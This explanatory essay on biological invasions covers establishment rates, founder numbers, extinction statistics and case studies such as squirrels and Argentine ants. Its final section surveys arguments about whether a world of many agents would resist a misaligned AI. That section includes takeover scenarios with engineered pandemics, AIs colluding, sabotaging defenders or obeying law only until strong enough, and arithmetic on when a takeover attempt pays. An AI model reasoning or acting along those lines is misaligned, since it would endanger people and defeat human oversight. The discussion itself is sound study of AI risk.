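On average, 51% of vertebrates passed each stage, compared with 24% of plants and 23% of invertebrates. Jeschke and Pyšek call the tens rule a "zombie idea" and propose 50% for vertebrates and 25% for everything else. Because the rates multiply over two stages, the tens rule predicts that one of 100 species reaching the wild will establish itself and spread, while the proposed rates predict about 6 for plants and 25 for vertebrates.

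The percentage also varies widely between places. *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), from the American climate research centre NE CASC, describes a study of more than 12,000 plant species by Will Pfadenhauer and Bethany Bradley, who counted an established plant as invasive if it did harm. On average, 17% to 25% of established plants became invasive, but the figure was as high as 33% on tropical islands and as low as 7.2% on some continental mainlands.

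### Failures that nobody recorded

All of these success rates may be too high, because failed introductions are easier to miss. Many people will report parakeets that breed in a city park for thirty years, but perhaps nobody will report a pair that escaped and died in its first winter. Suppose a region's records list 20 introduced species, 10 of which established themselves. The success rate appears to be 50%, but if another 80 species arrived and died out unnoticed, the true rate is the 10% that Williamson proposed.

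This bias has inflated the published rates for birds in Hawaii and Britain, even though biologists record failures better for birds and mammals than for other groups. The bias is probably worse for insects and plants, because hardly anyone notices when a few beetles or seedlings die. The true rates for insects and plants could be well below 25%.

Success rates also depend on whether biologists count species or attempts. The harlequin ladybird counts as one successful species in North America, although people released it there for some seventy years before it became established. Jeschke and Pyšek point out that the success rate for a given list of species therefore tends to rise as time passes and people keep trying. It also rises with the size of the region, because a species is more likely to find somewhere suitable in the United States than in Liechtenstein.

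Counting attempts avoids the first of these problems. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* reports that 744 of the 1,466 attempts in Blackburn and Duncan's worldwide records of bird introductions failed. But these records may also omit many failures.

Williamson made an exception for insects and other organisms that people release to control weeds. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* gives their establishment rate as 61% and attributes this partly to the large numbers released.

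### The number of founders

Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn proposed in *The role of propagule pressure in explaining species invasion* (2005) that propagule pressure, meaning how many groups arrive and how large they are, is a key reason some introduced populations succeed and others fail.

*Dissecting the null model for biological invasions* (Cassey, Delean and colleagues, 2018) pooled 56 studies of the relationship between the size of an introduction and its success. Larger introductions succeeded more often in every subset of the data. The average effect was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44 and was just as strong in worldwide surveys as in small experiments.

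Surveys alone could mislead, because people may release more individuals of the species they expect to do well. Experiments avoid this problem. In the eleven experimental studies that reported whether each population established itself, a tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11 (95% credible interval 7 to 18.5). If 10 founders had a 20% chance of success, 100 would have about a 74% chance. Most of the improvement came between 10 and 100 individuals, and biologists have found a similar range for birds released around the world.

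The effect was weaker in plants than in animals. It was also weaker in analyses that included other possible causes, perhaps because the number of founders partly stands in for something else, such as how fast a species breeds.

Even so, the number of founders predicts establishment more consistently than most species traits do. *Invaders on the Wing*, a review of a book on bird invasions, notes that earlier studies had generally failed to link such traits to establishment. Jeschke and Strayer (2006), in *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, wrote that nobody knew of any other generally strong influence on invasion success, although they then tested whether living alongside people was one.

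One likely reason is that whether a trait helps depends on the place. Thick fur helps a mammal in Norway but may harm it in Florida. A small population, however, is at risk anywhere, because a few accidents can wipe it out.

A simple calculation shows how numbers protect against such accidents. Suppose each founder has a probability p of leaving descendants that persist, and that the founders' fates are independent. All n founders fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

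Chance of establishment = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.01, each founder has a 99% chance of leaving no lasting descendants, but a large enough group will almost certainly succeed:

| Founders (n) | Chance of establishment |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

Going from 10 founders to 100 multiplies the odds of establishment by about 16 here, which is within the range Cassey and colleagues estimated from experiments. So bad luck that strikes each founder independently could account for much of the effect they found.

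In this calculation it makes no difference whether 100 founders arrive together or in ten groups of ten, but in nature it can. Simberloff (2009), in *Role of Propagule Pressure in Biological Invasions*, explains that a large group protects against chance in individual births and deaths, as when every chick in a tiny population happens to be male. Separate arrivals protect against conditions that harm a whole group at once, since a frost that kills one group can't harm another that lands the following spring. Sinclair and Arnott, in *Strength in size not numbers*, found that the size of each group mattered more in populations that reproduce sexually.

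### Minimum numbers

Group size can matter more partly because founders often need each other, for example to mate, defend themselves or attract pollinators. When individuals in a small population do worse because there are so few of them, biologists call it an Allee effect, after the American ecologist Warder Clyde Allee.

In a weak Allee effect, a small population grows more slowly than a larger one but still grows. It spends longer at sizes where bad luck can destroy it. In a strong Allee effect, a population below a certain threshold shrinks. A common equation for this is:

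Growth per individual = r × (N/A − 1) × (1 − N/K)

N is the population size, A is the threshold below which the population shrinks, K is the carrying capacity and r scales the growth rate. If A is 50 and K is 1,000, a group of 10 shrinks at a per-capita rate of 0.79r, while a group of 100 grows at 0.9r.

If the threshold is 50 founders, ten groups of ten that land years apart will probably all die out, whereas 100 founders that arrive together will probably succeed. Chance also matters, so a group of 45 may survive and a group of 60 may die out.

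Small groups can still add up if they arrive in the same place quickly enough. Suppose a population can grow without help once it passes 50, and ten newcomers land every month. If half of those present die between arrivals, the population never exceeds 20. If only a tenth die, the seventh group takes it past 50.

The spongy moth, a European insect whose caterpillars strip the leaves from American forests, has a strong Allee effect. Females of the European strain can't fly, so they attract males by scent, and where moths are sparse, many females never mate. American officials look for small colonies ahead of the main invasion and spread an artificial version of the scent, which makes it hard for males to find females. They don't have to kill every moth, because a colony below the threshold dies out on its own.

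Other species have invaded with very few founders. According to *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, five muskrats that escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905 started an invasion that covered Europe within three decades. The brown tree snake took over Guam from ten founders or fewer. Any threshold for these species must be very low.

Large groups can also fail. *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds* describes the release of 35 pairs of starlings in Portland, Oregon, in 1889 and 1892. They apparently died out, since Oregon's first accepted starling record dates from 1943. By then starlings were spreading across the continent from New York.

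Beyond some point, extra founders make little difference. *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success* simulated plant communities and found that raising arrivals to 100 individuals a year produced no further increase in successful invasions. If a species can't survive the climate or grow among the residents, no number of founders will give it a lasting population. The exception is a priority effect, where enough newcomers can overcome residents that would repel a smaller group.

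### Rats that arrive second

Rats are a good test of this exception because people have carried three similar species to islands around the world. Polynesian voyagers brought the small Pacific rat to many islands, and European ships later brought the larger ship rat and Norway rat. The later arrivals competed with the Pacific rat, which people had also introduced but which had had time to become established.

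Russell, Sataruddin and Heard (2014) modelled such contests in *Over-invasion by functionally equivalent invasive species*. "Over-invasion" means that one invasive species establishes itself where a similar one already lives. In their model, the outcome depends on the first species' advantage from being established and on how many of the second arrive. Under some conditions, an established species can repel one that would normally dominate it. A normally weaker species can also succeed when both arrive at the same time.

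The researchers compared the model with the history of the three rat species on islands and concluded that it fitted. But the later arrivals often won. Pacific rats disappeared from islands that ship rats and Norway rats reached, because the two European species outcompeted them. An established population can therefore hold off a stronger competitor, but its protection may end when enough of the competitors arrive.

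EBD-CSIC's *Ratas invasoras en una isla coralina*, a Spanish research institute's summary of a study on a Pacific coral atoll, reports that ship rats had recently invaded an island where Pacific rats lived. The ship rats were larger and more numerous. Chemical traces in the animals' tissues indicated that both species fed at the same level of the food web, and that Pacific rats also fed at that level on a nearby island without ship rats, so the ship rats had not pushed them into a different role. The researchers think the ship rats dominated by interference, keeping the smaller rats away from resources. The study compared only two islands, so other differences between them could have contributed.

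Residents also need to stay numerous to keep the advantage of being established. Russell and colleagues warn that eradicating one invasive rat species may make it easier for another to invade. Once the Pacific rats are gone, a ship rat that swims ashore meets no competitors, and a group too small to have displaced the Pacific rats may be large enough to found a population.

### Delays before a newcomer spreads

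A newcomer that seems to have failed may still spread later. Many species establish themselves but stay scarce for years or decades before spreading, as the Nile perch did in Lake Victoria. Biologists call this a lag phase.

Some delays are simply the early years of growth at a constant rate. Ten animals whose numbers double every year become 320 after five years and 10,240 after ten. If people notice the species only once there are several thousand, its population will seem to have stayed flat for most of a decade and then suddenly surged.

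In other cases the delay ends because something changes. A disturbance may free resources, a pollinator may arrive, or the newcomers may adapt. Simberloff suggests that continuing arrivals can help end a delay even when the species already seems established, because later founders, especially those from different places, bring genetic variation that the first ones lacked.

Biologists can't easily use records of sightings to tell these explanations apart. They also can't tell which of the scarce species now living in a country will eventually spread. Some use the term "invasion debt" for the invasions still to come from past introductions.

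### No levelling-off worldwide

If resident communities were filling up, the number of new species that establish themselves each year should eventually fall. In *No saturation in the accumulation of alien species worldwide*, Seebens, Blackburn and colleagues (2017) looked for such a decline using 45,813 first records of 16,926 species. Each record is the earliest report of an established introduced species in one of 282 countries, islands or other regions.

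Between 1500 and 1800 there were about eight first records a year. The annual number rose almost continuously after 1800, apart from dips during the two world wars, and reached 585 in 1996. More than a third of all first records dated from 1970 to 2014. The trend was similar on islands and mainlands.

The exceptions were mammals and fishes, whose rates fell after about 1950. Seebens and colleagues attribute the decline in mammals mainly to fewer releases of game animals and stricter rules for fur farms. *Biological invasions*, a 2025 global assessment, finds that rates are still rising for every group except mammals. Even heavily invaded places continue to gain species. *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* estimates that about 17 to 20 establish themselves in Hawaii each year.

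These figures are limited as evidence about resistance. First records depend on how hard people look, and a species that crosses a border on its own adds another record. Counting only the first record on each continent gave similar but less clear trends. Above all, the database contains only successes. If attempts doubled and the proportion that failed stayed the same, successes would double too.

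More attempts seem to be a large part of the explanation. For groups that people mostly transport by accident, such as insects, molluscs and algae, first records closely followed the value of imports. In *The more you introduce the more you get*, Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn (2009) use the term colonisation pressure for the number of species introduced to a place, including those that fail to establish. They argue that the more species people introduce, the more should establish, however strongly the resident species resist.

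New Zealand provides a partial test because it reduced the number of attempted introductions. In 1993 it adopted a law that bars any species not on an approved list until officials have assessed the risk. First records of new plants dropped in the 1990s. The change at the border is a likelier cause than a sudden improvement in native plants' ability to compete. Most other countries ban only listed species, so their laws can't stop a newcomer that nobody yet knows is harmful.

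### What a run of failures can tell us

Suppose that each introduction of a certain bird has a 2% chance of success. There is a 36% chance that fifty introductions will all fail, and a biologist who saw this might wrongly conclude that the residents or the climate had made the place secure. With another 200 introductions, the chance of at least one success is 98%.

The fifty failures make it unlikely that the chance per attempt is as high as 10%, and the next attempt will probably fail as well. But we can't tell from them whether the chance is 2% or zero, and at 2% the bird would probably establish itself eventually if attempts continued.

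Past failures are even less informative when the next attempt is different. The next group may be ten times as large, come from a population that has already succeeded elsewhere, or land just after a fire. The harlequin ladybird succeeded in North America after decades of failed releases.

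## Once a newcomer is established, do the residents disappear?

The effect of a successful introduction on the residents depends on what biologists count. The newcomer may simply add a species to the place, make residents scarcer, or eliminate one from a lake or valley (local extinction). Global extinction, the loss of a species everywhere, is much rarer.

In North America the zebra mussel has done all of these things except cause a global extinction. *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions* notes that zebra mussels greatly reduce the number of native mussel and clam species but increase the diversity of other invertebrates, so a lake can gain species overall while its native mussels disappear. *Assessing species invasions as a cause of extinction* (Ricciardi 2004) reports that several native mussel populations in the St Lawrence River had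 survived decades of environmental damage but died out within a few years of the zebra mussel's arrival. Native mussels also survive better when researchers pick the zebra mussels off their shells, so pollution can't be the only cause.

### Islands that gained plants

The best evidence that newcomers add to the residents rather than replace them comes from plants on oceanic islands. In *Species invasions and extinction* (2008), Dov Sax and Steven Gaines reported that these islands had about as many established introduced plant species as native ones, so their total had roughly doubled. New Zealand had about 2,000 of each and had lost only three native species. On many islands the number of introduced species had risen steadily, with no sign of levelling off. *Drivers of the relative richness of naturalized and invasive plant species* finds that introduced plants now outnumber native ones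 on more than a quarter of islands.

Birds followed a different pattern. Sax, Gaines and James Brown found in 2002 that many native land bird species had died out on oceanic islands, but about as many introduced species had established themselves, so the total number of species had hardly changed.

Sax and Gaines also considered that if an island's plants did reach saturation, new species might stop establishing themselves, or might continue to do so while others died out faster. *Strong indication of an extinction‐based saturation of the flora*, a study of the Robinson Crusoe Islands off Chile, reports signs of the second outcome, so other islands may not keep gaining plant species without losing some.

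Mark Davis, who had helped develop the theory of fluctuating resources, argued in *Biotic Globalization* (2003) that competition from newcomers is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction among residents, worldwide or even within most communities, compared with predation or habitat loss.

Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, questioned the evidence that introduced species cause declines, because the species blamed for a decline may have accompanied it without causing it. They re-examined a list of threatened species in the United States, including 602 plants for which introduced species were among the threats. Only 4% of these plants faced competition from introduced plants without also facing habitat damage or introduced grazing animals. They argued that if competition were a main cause of decline, it would more often be the only threat.

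That inference is open to doubt, because a plant may face both grazing and competition, and the list doesn't show which matters more. Still, the list illustrates how hard it is to blame a plant's decline on competition alone.

### Survivors that may be dying out

Downey and Richardson (2016), in *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions*, accept that no known native plant has gone extinct entirely because of introduced plants. They object to treating that as evidence of safety, because extinction is the last of six thresholds:

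1. Deaths exceed births and arrivals, so a population shrinks.
2. No living plants remain in one or more places, but their seeds survive in the soil.
3. The seeds in one or more of those places die too.
4. No living plants remain anywhere, but some places still have seeds.
5. No plants or seeds remain in the wild, though people may have some in gardens or seed banks.
6. The last plants and seeds in people's care die.

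Many native plants have crossed the early thresholds. At a site in New Zealand, 24% of native plant species disappeared over the 26 years in which the introduced vine *Clematis vitalba* invaded. The losses included 37% of the herbs but no tall trees. Trees can outlive a 26-year study even if none of their seedlings survive.

Ecologists call future extinctions caused by past changes an extinction debt. Suppose a plant has 100,000 individuals and loses 2% of them every year. After a century it has about 13,000, and after three centuries about 230. It doesn't fall below one individual for roughly 570 years, and until then biologists would count it as present. Seeds in the soil can extend the delay, since some may survive for more than 400 years.

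Benjamin Gilbert and Jonathan Levine studied such a debt in native plants after introduced grasses invaded their habitat. The plants survived in refuges that the grasses had not taken over. But the refuges had become smaller, and fewer seeds travelled between them, so a species that died out in one was less likely to return. They estimated from models that extinction could take hundreds of years.

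A claim of extinction debt needs separate evidence, such as falling numbers or a failure to reproduce, because anyone can describe a surviving species as one that hasn't died out yet. Residents may also adapt before they disappear. Sheppard and colleagues' data suggested that resistance to introduced plants recovers after about two centuries, but that finding was uncertain.

Counts of past extinctions can also miss early ones. *Emergent patterns of island biodiversity in the Anthropocene* describes islands that people have been changing for millennia. A plant that died out before any botanist visited would be missing from the lists of both native and extinct species, unless its remains survive.

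### Losses in invaded places

Declines are easier to measure than extinctions. *Invasion impacts in terrestrial ecosystems* (Thakur, Gu and colleagues, 2025) pooled 2,223 results from 775 studies on land. The two most consistent harmful effects were that invasive plants reduced the diversity of native plants and that greenhouse gas emissions increased. The emissions result showed signs of publication bias, where studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

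Native plant diversity fell further where the invaders had been present longer, while the invaders' effects on soil tended to weaken. An extinction debt would produce this kind of growing loss, but these losses are from invaded places, and the plants may survive elsewhere. Contrary to earlier studies, the number of native plant species did not strongly predict how much harm invasive plants did. More than three-quarters of the research concerned plants, so the results are weaker evidence about animals.

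*Nonnative tree invaders lead to declines in native tree species richness* (2025) used more than five million tree measurements and also found losses among native trees.

These findings are compatible with Sax and Gaines's island counts. An island might have ten meadows, each with the same 20 native plant species. A newcomer invades eight of the meadows and eliminates the same five natives from each. Each invaded meadow now has 16 species instead of 20, but all the natives survive in the other two meadows, so the island as a whole has gained a species. The five natives have lost most of their habitat, though, and another invasion or a fire could eliminate them.

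### How many extinctions involve invaders?

Estimates of the share of extinctions that involve introduced species range from under 2% to over 60%, even though most of the estimates come from the same database, the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). The Red List records how close species are to extinction and, where possible, why.

Gurevitch and Padilla found that fewer than 2% of 762 extinct species had an introduced species listed as a cause. In *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions*, Clavero and García-Berthou (2005) pointed out that the field Gurevitch and Padilla had searched was blank for 723 of the 762 species, including all 129 extinct birds. The written notes often did give a cause. For example, the robust white-eye of Lord Howe Island was common before 1918 but quickly died out after black rats arrived. Clavero and García-Berthou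 read the records one by one and found causes for the extinction of 170 animals. Invasive species were involved in 54% of those extinctions.

In *Alien versus native species as drivers of recent extinctions*, Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi (2019) found that introduced species had contributed to 300 of 935 plant and animal extinctions, or 32%. They counted species that survive only in captivity or cultivation as extinct. No cause was listed for 461 of the 935 extinctions, and leaving those out raises the share to 63%.

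In 2023 the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which reviews research for governments, concluded that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%. About 90% of the extinctions it attributed mainly to invasive species happened on islands. IUCN notes that the 60% figure also uses Red List data.

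Peh and Bird (2026), in *The Link Between Invasive Alien Species and Extinction*, applied a stricter test. They counted an invasive species as the sole cause only if the record listed its role as confirmed or highly likely. Of these cases, 91% were on islands.

| Source | Extinctions counted | Invaders contributed | Invaders acted alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurevitch and Padilla | 762 species | under 2% | not given |
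| Clavero and García-Berthou | 170 animals with a known cause | 54% | 20% |
| Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi | all 935 species | 32% | 13% |
| The same data | 474 species with a listed cause | 63% | 27% |
| IPBES | recorded extinctions | 60% | 16% |
| Peh and Bird | 981 species | 22%, or 35% with likely and possible cases | 9% |

The low figures count extinctions with unknown causes as not caused by invaders. The high figures apply to all extinctions only if the unexplained ones resemble the explained ones. The two groups may differ, because a biologist is more likely to notice rats overrunning a small island than a slow decline with several causes. The true share could therefore lie between a third and two-thirds.

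A few species did much of the damage, so even the highest figure doesn't mean that most newcomers are dangerous. People released the predatory rosy wolfsnail on Pacific islands to control the giant African snail. The wolfsnail attacked the native snails instead and may have eliminated at least 134 species, according to Blackburn, Bellard and Ricciardi.

Native species can also do harm, but this rarely leads to extinction. In the same data, they contributed to fewer than 5% of plant extinctions and 3% of animal extinctions, and were never the only cause.

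### How newcomers eliminate residents

Predators have the clearest record of causing extinctions, especially when other prey keeps them numerous, as it did the brown tree snake on Guam.

Disease can likewise keep killing a scarce species if another species carries it. In Gurevitch and Padilla's American data, all the threatened birds affected by introduced diseases lived in Hawaii, where introduced mosquitoes spread malaria among them. The worst known case is a fungus that infects amphibians' skin. Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of which they presumed extinct.

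A competitor is less likely to eliminate a resident, because niche differences help the resident recover when it becomes rare. The resident may also survive in places that don't suit the newcomer. Competition can still eliminate a resident that lacks such an advantage, but slowly. Peh and Bird say biologists don't yet know whether competition causes fewer extinctions than predation or just takes longer.

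Hybridisation can eliminate a species without reducing the number of animals. Suppose one duck in ten is a newcomer, ducks of both species pair at random, and the hybrids breed normally. Only 81% of the next generation have two native parents. After five generations, about 3% of the ducks have purely native ancestry, though the flock is just as large. Something like this threatened the white-headed duck in Spain, which began to interbreed with North American ruddy ducks that had spread from Britain. Spain and Britain both responded by shooting ruddy ducks.

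Gurevitch and Padilla found hybridisation listed as a threat to only 22 of 930 American species. Downey and Richardson add that hybridisation sometimes creates new kinds of plant, but expect those gains to be trivial compared with the losses invasive plants cause.

### Red and grey squirrels

Both competition and disease helped grey squirrels replace Britain's red squirrels. People began releasing the North American greys in Britain in 1876. Greys are larger than reds and live at higher densities in broadleaved woods. They digest acorns better and eat much of the other food that reds depend on. Where greys are numerous, fewer young reds survive to join the population.

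Many greys also carry squirrelpox, a virus that seldom makes them ill. Infected red squirrels develop sores around the eyes, mouth and feet, and usually die within a few weeks. In a survey that Anthony Sainsbury and colleagues published in 2000, about 60% of apparently healthy greys in England and Wales had antibodies to the virus, a sign of past infection, compared with about 3% of reds. The figure for reds may be low because few survive infection. Daniel Tompkins and colleagues later infected captive squirrels of both species, and only the reds became seriously ill.

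An outbreak among reds alone might die out. But greys keep the virus circulating and can pass it back to the remaining reds when the two species meet. Greys then move into the woods where reds have died.

In 2006, Steven Rushton and colleagues compared regions with and without the squirrelpox virus. Grey squirrels replaced red squirrels 17 to 25 times as fast where the greys carried it. But greys have also replaced reds in parts of northern Italy, where biologists have found no squirrelpox. Competition was therefore enough to displace red squirrels, and disease made the process much faster.

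Britain now has roughly 2.7 million grey squirrels and fewer than 300,000 red squirrels, with most of the reds in Scotland. Red squirrels also live across Europe and northern Asia, so this is a severe local loss rather than a global extinction.

The displacement of red squirrels by greys has also proved partly reversible. The pine marten, a native predator that people had nearly wiped out in much of Britain and Ireland, has been returning. In the Irish midlands, Emma Sheehy and Colin Lawton found that greys had become rare where martens were common, and that reds had come back. Greys may be easier for martens to catch because they spend more time on the ground, and because reds have lived alongside martens for thousands of years.

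### Argentine ants

Argentine ants are small and individually weak, yet they have displaced native ants in California, southern Europe and other places with a similar climate. In their native South America, neighbouring groups of colonies fight at their borders, but where the species has been introduced, ants from nests hundreds of kilometres apart often treat each other as nestmates. Biologists call such a network of nests a supercolony. The largest in California runs along most of the coast, and one in Europe stretches about 6,000 kilometres from Italy to north-western Spain.

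Ants recognise nestmates by the chemicals on their bodies. Neil Tsutsui, Andrew Suarez and colleagues proposed in 2000 that the few founders of the Californian population brought little genetic variety, so their descendants smell too alike to tell nestmates from ants of other nests. Others think selection favoured colonies that stopped fighting. Jes Pedersen and colleagues later found that Argentine ants in their native range also form supercolonies, though far smaller ones, so the invaders may have expanded an existing way of life rather than lost their aggression altogether.

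Whatever its origin, the truce helps colonies grow. In 1998, David Holway, Suarez and Ted Case kept pairs of Argentine ant colonies in the laboratory. Pairs that fought lost more workers, collected less food and grew less than pairs that tolerated each other. In the wild, colonies that don't have to defend borders against their own species can send more of their workers to find food, and the extra food supports still more workers.

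The outcome of many contests with native ants then depends mainly on numbers. Under a formula that the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised for human battles, if everyone can fight at once, a side's strength is the fighting ability of each member multiplied by the square of their number. Suppose a native worker fights four times as well as an Argentine ant. Fifty natives have a strength of 4 × 50², or 10,000, while 200 Argentine ants have 1 × 200², or 40,000. Real fights may not follow the formula, because in a narrow tunnel only the ants in front can fight.

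Argentine ants also find food quickly and then hold it. Most of the native ants that Holway studied in northern California were good at only one of these. As the invaders advanced, they eliminated most of the native species that forage above ground. Some ants that live underground or are active in cold weather survived, which fits the idea that residents are protected by being different from a competitor. The invasion also harmed other animals, including the coast horned lizard, which eats native ants but grows poorly on Argentine ones.

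### Invasions that collapse

Some successful newcomers later decline without anyone controlling them, as Canadian waterweed did in Britain and Argentine ants have in New Zealand. The ants arrived there around 1990. Two decades later, Meghan Cooling and colleagues revisited infested sites and found that the ants had disappeared or collapsed at 40% of them. Populations lasted about 14 years on average. Other ant species had recovered at least partly. Nobody knows what caused the collapses.

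An invader's effects can also fade while it remains common. At a field station in Texas, Sanford Porter and Dolores Savignano found 70% fewer native ant species where fire ants had invaded. Lloyd Morrison repeated the survey 12 years later and found about as many native species as before the invasion. Fire ants were still the most abundant ant species, though there were fewer of them than at their peak.

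Nobody knows what proportion of invasions end with the invader's population collapsing. Daniel Simberloff and Leah Gibbons searched for examples in 2004 and found many anecdotes but few well-documented cases, and even in those the cause was usually unproven. They advised land managers not to rely on an invader disappearing by itself.

David Strayer and colleagues showed in 2017 that a common way of measuring collapses exaggerates them. Biologists often compare the highest count on record with the lowest one after it. Suppose yearly counts of a fish are 60, 100, 70, 40, 90 and 60. The fall from 100 to 40 looks like a 60% collapse, but the last count is the same as the first, and the numbers may simply vary from year to year. A longer series would help, but researchers often start counting when an invader is already a nuisance and stop when it no longer seems a problem.

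A newcomer's collapse also helps only the residents that still exist. New Zealand's other ants could return because they had survived nearby. The rosy wolfsnail drove some Pacific snails extinct, and those species would not return even if it vanished from the region.

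## Who argues that a world full of agents would resist a new AI, and on what grounds?

The writers who expect existing agents to stop a hostile new AI include economists, computer scientists and anonymous commenters. Some base their argument on competition and the law, others on defensive technology, slow progress or ecology. Refuting one of these arguments need not refute the others.

Most of these writers accept, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI could be misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. They dispute that such an AI could take over.

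### Competitors, courts and police

In 2025 a commenter writing as Roko replied to "The Problem", an essay arguing that a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would wipe out humanity. Roko argues that for several thousand years, events have mostly resulted from many agents interacting rather than from the will of one powerful ruler. Roko expects the same of a world with advanced AI, where dozens or hundreds of AI designs would run as thousands to quintillions of copies, many of them working in competing firms.

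Roko argues that a hostile AI firm would face every other AI firm and every AI-backed government, and compares it to a cat-food company that tries to conquer the world so that it can make as much cat food as it likes. Rivals that kept improving their flavours would take the company's customers, and governments and police that specialise in preventing coups would probably defeat it, since they start with more resources. Stealing and killing destroy more than they gain, so Roko expects AIs to uphold property rights whatever their goals are. Roko thinks a system of rights that excluded people is possible but hard to reach step by step from today's.

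This version resembles Elton's biotic resistance.

The argument that a world full of agents would resist a new AI depends on the AIs having different interests, and critics in the same discussion disputed that. Two copies of a model that wants a particular outcome have no reason to compete over it. If a billion firms all ran on a few scheming models, they might behave like a few agents. Roko answered that people could identify such models and shut them out of the economy, and could reward AIs that provided proof of a plot. The critics doubted that people could judge such reports. Two AIs might agree about everything that people can check within three months but disagree about what effects a decision will have five years later. Roko expects AIs to build track records that would help people choose between them.

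Another critic argued that capable AIs could legally take everything people own through manipulative advertising, small print in contracts, and lobbying to change the rules. The critic cited enclosure in England, where landowners legally took over land that villagers had lived off. Others replied that England later grew much richer, but this did little for the villagers who had lost their land. Roko accepted that elites might use AI to dispossess ordinary people, but called this a different danger from an AI takeover. The dangers do differ, but the concession matters because property rights could prevent a coup and still leave most people with nothing.

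### When a takeover is a bad bet

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, argued in 2024 that a misaligned AI would usually do better by compromising than by fighting, unless it were vastly more powerful than everyone else combined, including other AIs. He reasoned that taking over the world is risky, and that an AI able to earn a fortune lawfully would have little reason to try. He compared such an AI to Jeff Bezos, who would gain nothing by robbing a minimum-wage worker.

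Whether AIs would gain from attempting a takeover depends on their chance of success and on what they could get lawfully. Suppose that people collectively control 20% of the world's resources and four AIs control 20% each. A successful takeover would give everything to the AIs that took part, and a failed one would leave them with nothing. An AI that acts alone with a 5% chance of success can expect 5% of the total, so it does better to keep its lawful 20%. If all four act together with a 90% chance and split the total equally, each can expect 22.5%, which is more than it has now. They need at least an 80% chance to do as well as they would by keeping their current shares. If each AI expected to reach 24% through lawful trade, they would need a 96% chance, because people would have only 4% left to take.

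Barnett also argued, in an April 2024 discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, that the ability needed to take over the world rises with the general level of technology. On this view, a person who invents a gun gains little power if everyone else can have one too, and being very clever gives an AI no overwhelming advantage if many others are equally clever. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* notes that classic arguments about AI risk assume an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the AI's choice about whether to try becomes much more complicated.

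In ecological terms, Barnett describes a newcomer that joins a community without displacing its residents.

Critics replied that AIs might obey the law only until they were strong enough to ignore it. They could then share the world among themselves, leaving people nothing to bargain with. The raw materials in a city might be worth more to them than the labour of its inhabitants. Barnett suggested that people could live on capital and pensions, as retired people do now, and that AIs would have reason to protect such income because newer models would make them obsolete too. But Barnett was very worried about wars between AIs, which could kill many people even if none of the AIs intended to.

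Rivalry can also make a hostile AI act sooner. Suppose its chance of defeating humanity is 1% now and doubles every year, but it would then have to beat any rival AIs. Suppose also that the contenders are equally matched, and that their number, counting the AI itself, starts at one and grows by half every year. After six years its chance against humanity is 64%, but there are about 11 contenders, so its overall chance is about 6%, and it still gains by waiting. If the number of contenders triples each year instead, its overall chance falls to about 0.7% after one year, so it does best to attack at once. A world that fills quickly with rivals might therefore see many early, clumsy attacks, which would at least warn people of the danger.

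### Good AIs against bad ones

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, expects society to control AI much as it controls companies. In an interview carried by Gizmodo, he said that "checks and balances" already keep bad actors from gaining unlimited power, and that rules and laws will do the same for AI. He has also proposed building AI systems to stop dangerous ones. In an early version of this idea, which Muehlhauser discusses, LeCun suggested half-jokingly that narrow AIs built for the purpose could defeat an evil general-purpose AI. He later compared such systems to a police force with authority over AIs but not over people.

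Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes the most detailed case for defence. His *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises a well-known scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's worse ending, a misaligned AI gains control of the world, secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

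Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters. Buterin estimates that better air would cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut spread by a factor of 18, which Buterin thinks would be enough to stop even measles.

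The defence has to cover more than disease. Buterin expects developers to use AI to find flaws in their code before they release it, and individuals to have their own AIs that warn them when another AI is manipulating them. Local authorities would also have to control their own physical security, so that one AI could not disable it everywhere. The defences would not have to be perfect, because an attack that might partly fail is a poor gamble for an AI that is already powerful.

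The nearest ecological parallel is biological control.

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and agreed that a friendly rival AI could block any particular line of attack if it prepared in time. But Kokotajlo expects a six-month lead to be too large for the defenders to overcome, because the stronger AI could think of an attack they had missed or sabotage their preparations. Kokotajlo would find it more reassuring if several companies were within three months of the leader, but only if at least one of them had a trustworthy AI, and thinks that making an AI trustworthy would itself set a company back by more than three months.

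Tom Davidson, another commenter, thought a six-month delay might not matter, because building factories and armies takes years. The two disagree mainly about whether the leader can turn better ideas into physical power before the defenders catch up.

Other replies concern who would build the defences. Abram Demski pointed out that in the scenario AI would build them all, and the best AIs would be working together. Those AIs could fail to develop any defence that stood in their way, or produce a poor version of it. Davidson suggested having human experts independently list the most promising defences, to reveal any suspicious gap in the AI's list. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such a gap meant. Even if the local defences worked, a country might be secure against hacking and still lose to an army of robots.

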